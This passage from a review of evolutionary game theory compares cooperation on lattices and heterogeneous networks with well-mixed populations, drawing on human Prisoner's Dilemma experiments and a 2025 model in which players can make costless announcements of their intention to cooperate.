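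The formulas apply better to random networks than to lattices, because the approximation behind them ignores clustering (closed triangles of neighbours). For large k, Δ goes to zero and the ordinary replicator equation returns. Simulations on the eight-neighbour lattice broadly agree with this picture. When Roca and colleagues weakened selection under the Fermi rule, the results moved closer to the well-mixed reference, and the previously unequal effects on the Stag Hunt and Snowdrift became similar in size.

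### People on a lattice and on an uneven network

Some simulations suggested that networks help cooperators most when a few individuals have many more neighbours than the rest. Antonioni and Tomassini (2012), in *Cooperation on Social Networks and Its Robustness*, simulated populations of 4,000 on such networks, with an average of eight neighbours, and found substantial cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. This cooperation disappeared when individuals compared their average payoff per game instead of their total. Part of the effect therefore comes from well-connected individuals playing more games and earning higher total payoffs.

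All these models assume that individuals copy neighbours who earn more. *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues, 2012) tested how networks affect cooperation among 1,229 people. Of these, 625 played on a 25 × 25 lattice with four neighbours each, and 604 played on a network where the number of neighbours ranged from two to 16. In each round, players chose whether to cooperate with all their neighbours or defect against all of them. Two cooperators earned 7 each, a defector earned 10 from a cooperator, and anyone who faced a defector earned nothing. In normalised form T is 1.43 and S is 0, which is the boundary case that Nowak and May studied. For these payoffs, simulations with imitation predicted a high level of cooperation, while the replicator equation predicts none.

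Neither prediction was right. On both networks, cooperation began at about 60%, quickly fell to about 40%, and then declined slowly to about 30%. The curves for the two networks were almost identical.

After 51 rounds with fixed neighbours, the same people played 59 control rounds in which the computer gave everyone new neighbours each round. This imitates random meetings while keeping the number of partners the same. Cooperation started at about the low level where the fixed-neighbour rounds had ended. This may partly reflect what people had learned in those rounds, so the control is better evidence about the final level of cooperation than about the path towards it.

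The players' choices explain why the network made no difference. People who had just cooperated were more likely to do so again if many of their neighbours had cooperated, while people who had just defected mostly ignored their neighbours or even exploited them. The researchers call this moody conditional cooperation. A few players cooperated in more than 70% of rounds, and a sizeable group in fewer than 20%. The payoffs on the screen did not predict what people did next, and if people don't copy those who earn more, higher earnings can't help a cluster of cooperators spread. Gracia-Lázaro (2012), in *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity*, had predicted from this behaviour that networks and well-mixed populations would reach the same level of cooperation.

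A smaller experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012) analysed 400 players, in 15 groups on a fixed lattice and 10 groups in which players' neighbours changed after every interaction. Cooperation was substantially lower than lattice models predict.

The large experiment may have discouraged cooperation because players could not punish a defecting neighbour without also defecting against the cooperating ones. According to *Rethinking network reciprocity over social ties* (2018), later work found that cooperation on fixed networks increases when people can choose separately for each neighbour. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues limit their conclusion to humans and expect that networks may still matter elsewhere, for example among microbes.

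### A recent use of the well-mixed control

Researchers still use a well-mixed population as the control when they test a new explanation for cooperation. Song, Shen and Han (2025), in *Network reciprocity turns cheap talk into a force for cooperation*, ask whether it helps if players can announce, at no cost and without commitment, that they intend to cooperate. The game is a donation game with S = −r and T = 1 + r, and there are four strategies:

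- Unconditional cooperators announce cooperation and cooperate.
- Unconditional defectors announce nothing and defect.
- Conditional cooperators announce cooperation and cooperate only with others who do the same.
- Strategic defectors announce cooperation and defect.

The two strategies that take announcements into account, or use them to deceive, also pay a small cost for the mental effort.

In the well-mixed population, with r = 0.2, announcements sustain cooperation only if selection is weak. Under strong selection, cooperators appear briefly at low frequencies when the mental cost is small and die out once it reaches about 0.2. On a 200 × 200 lattice where each player has four neighbours, with the same r, some cooperators survive at mental costs up to about 0.26. At costs between 0.16 and 0.26, unconditional cooperators survive alongside conditional ones, who help protect them. At higher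 costs, the conditional strategies die out and unconditional defectors take over.

That last result is a second control, because it shows what the lattice achieves without useful announcements. Neither the lattice nor announcements alone can save cooperation at r = 0.2, but the lattice alone is sufficient at r = 0.02.

Running the lattice simulation on a complete network would have been a stricter well-mixed control. For the well-mixed case, Song and colleagues use average payoffs to calculate how often the population switches between uniform states when mutations are extremely rare. On the lattice they simulate individuals, with total payoffs from four games and a stronger response to payoff differences. These differences in method, rather than the links, could explain some of the gap between the two results. The main conclusion probably doesn't depend on them, because in a large well-mixed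 population a strategic defector always out-earns a conditional cooperator. Once conditional cooperators are rare, announcing cooperation brings almost no extra help, and an unconditional defector out-earns a strategic one by avoiding the mental cost.
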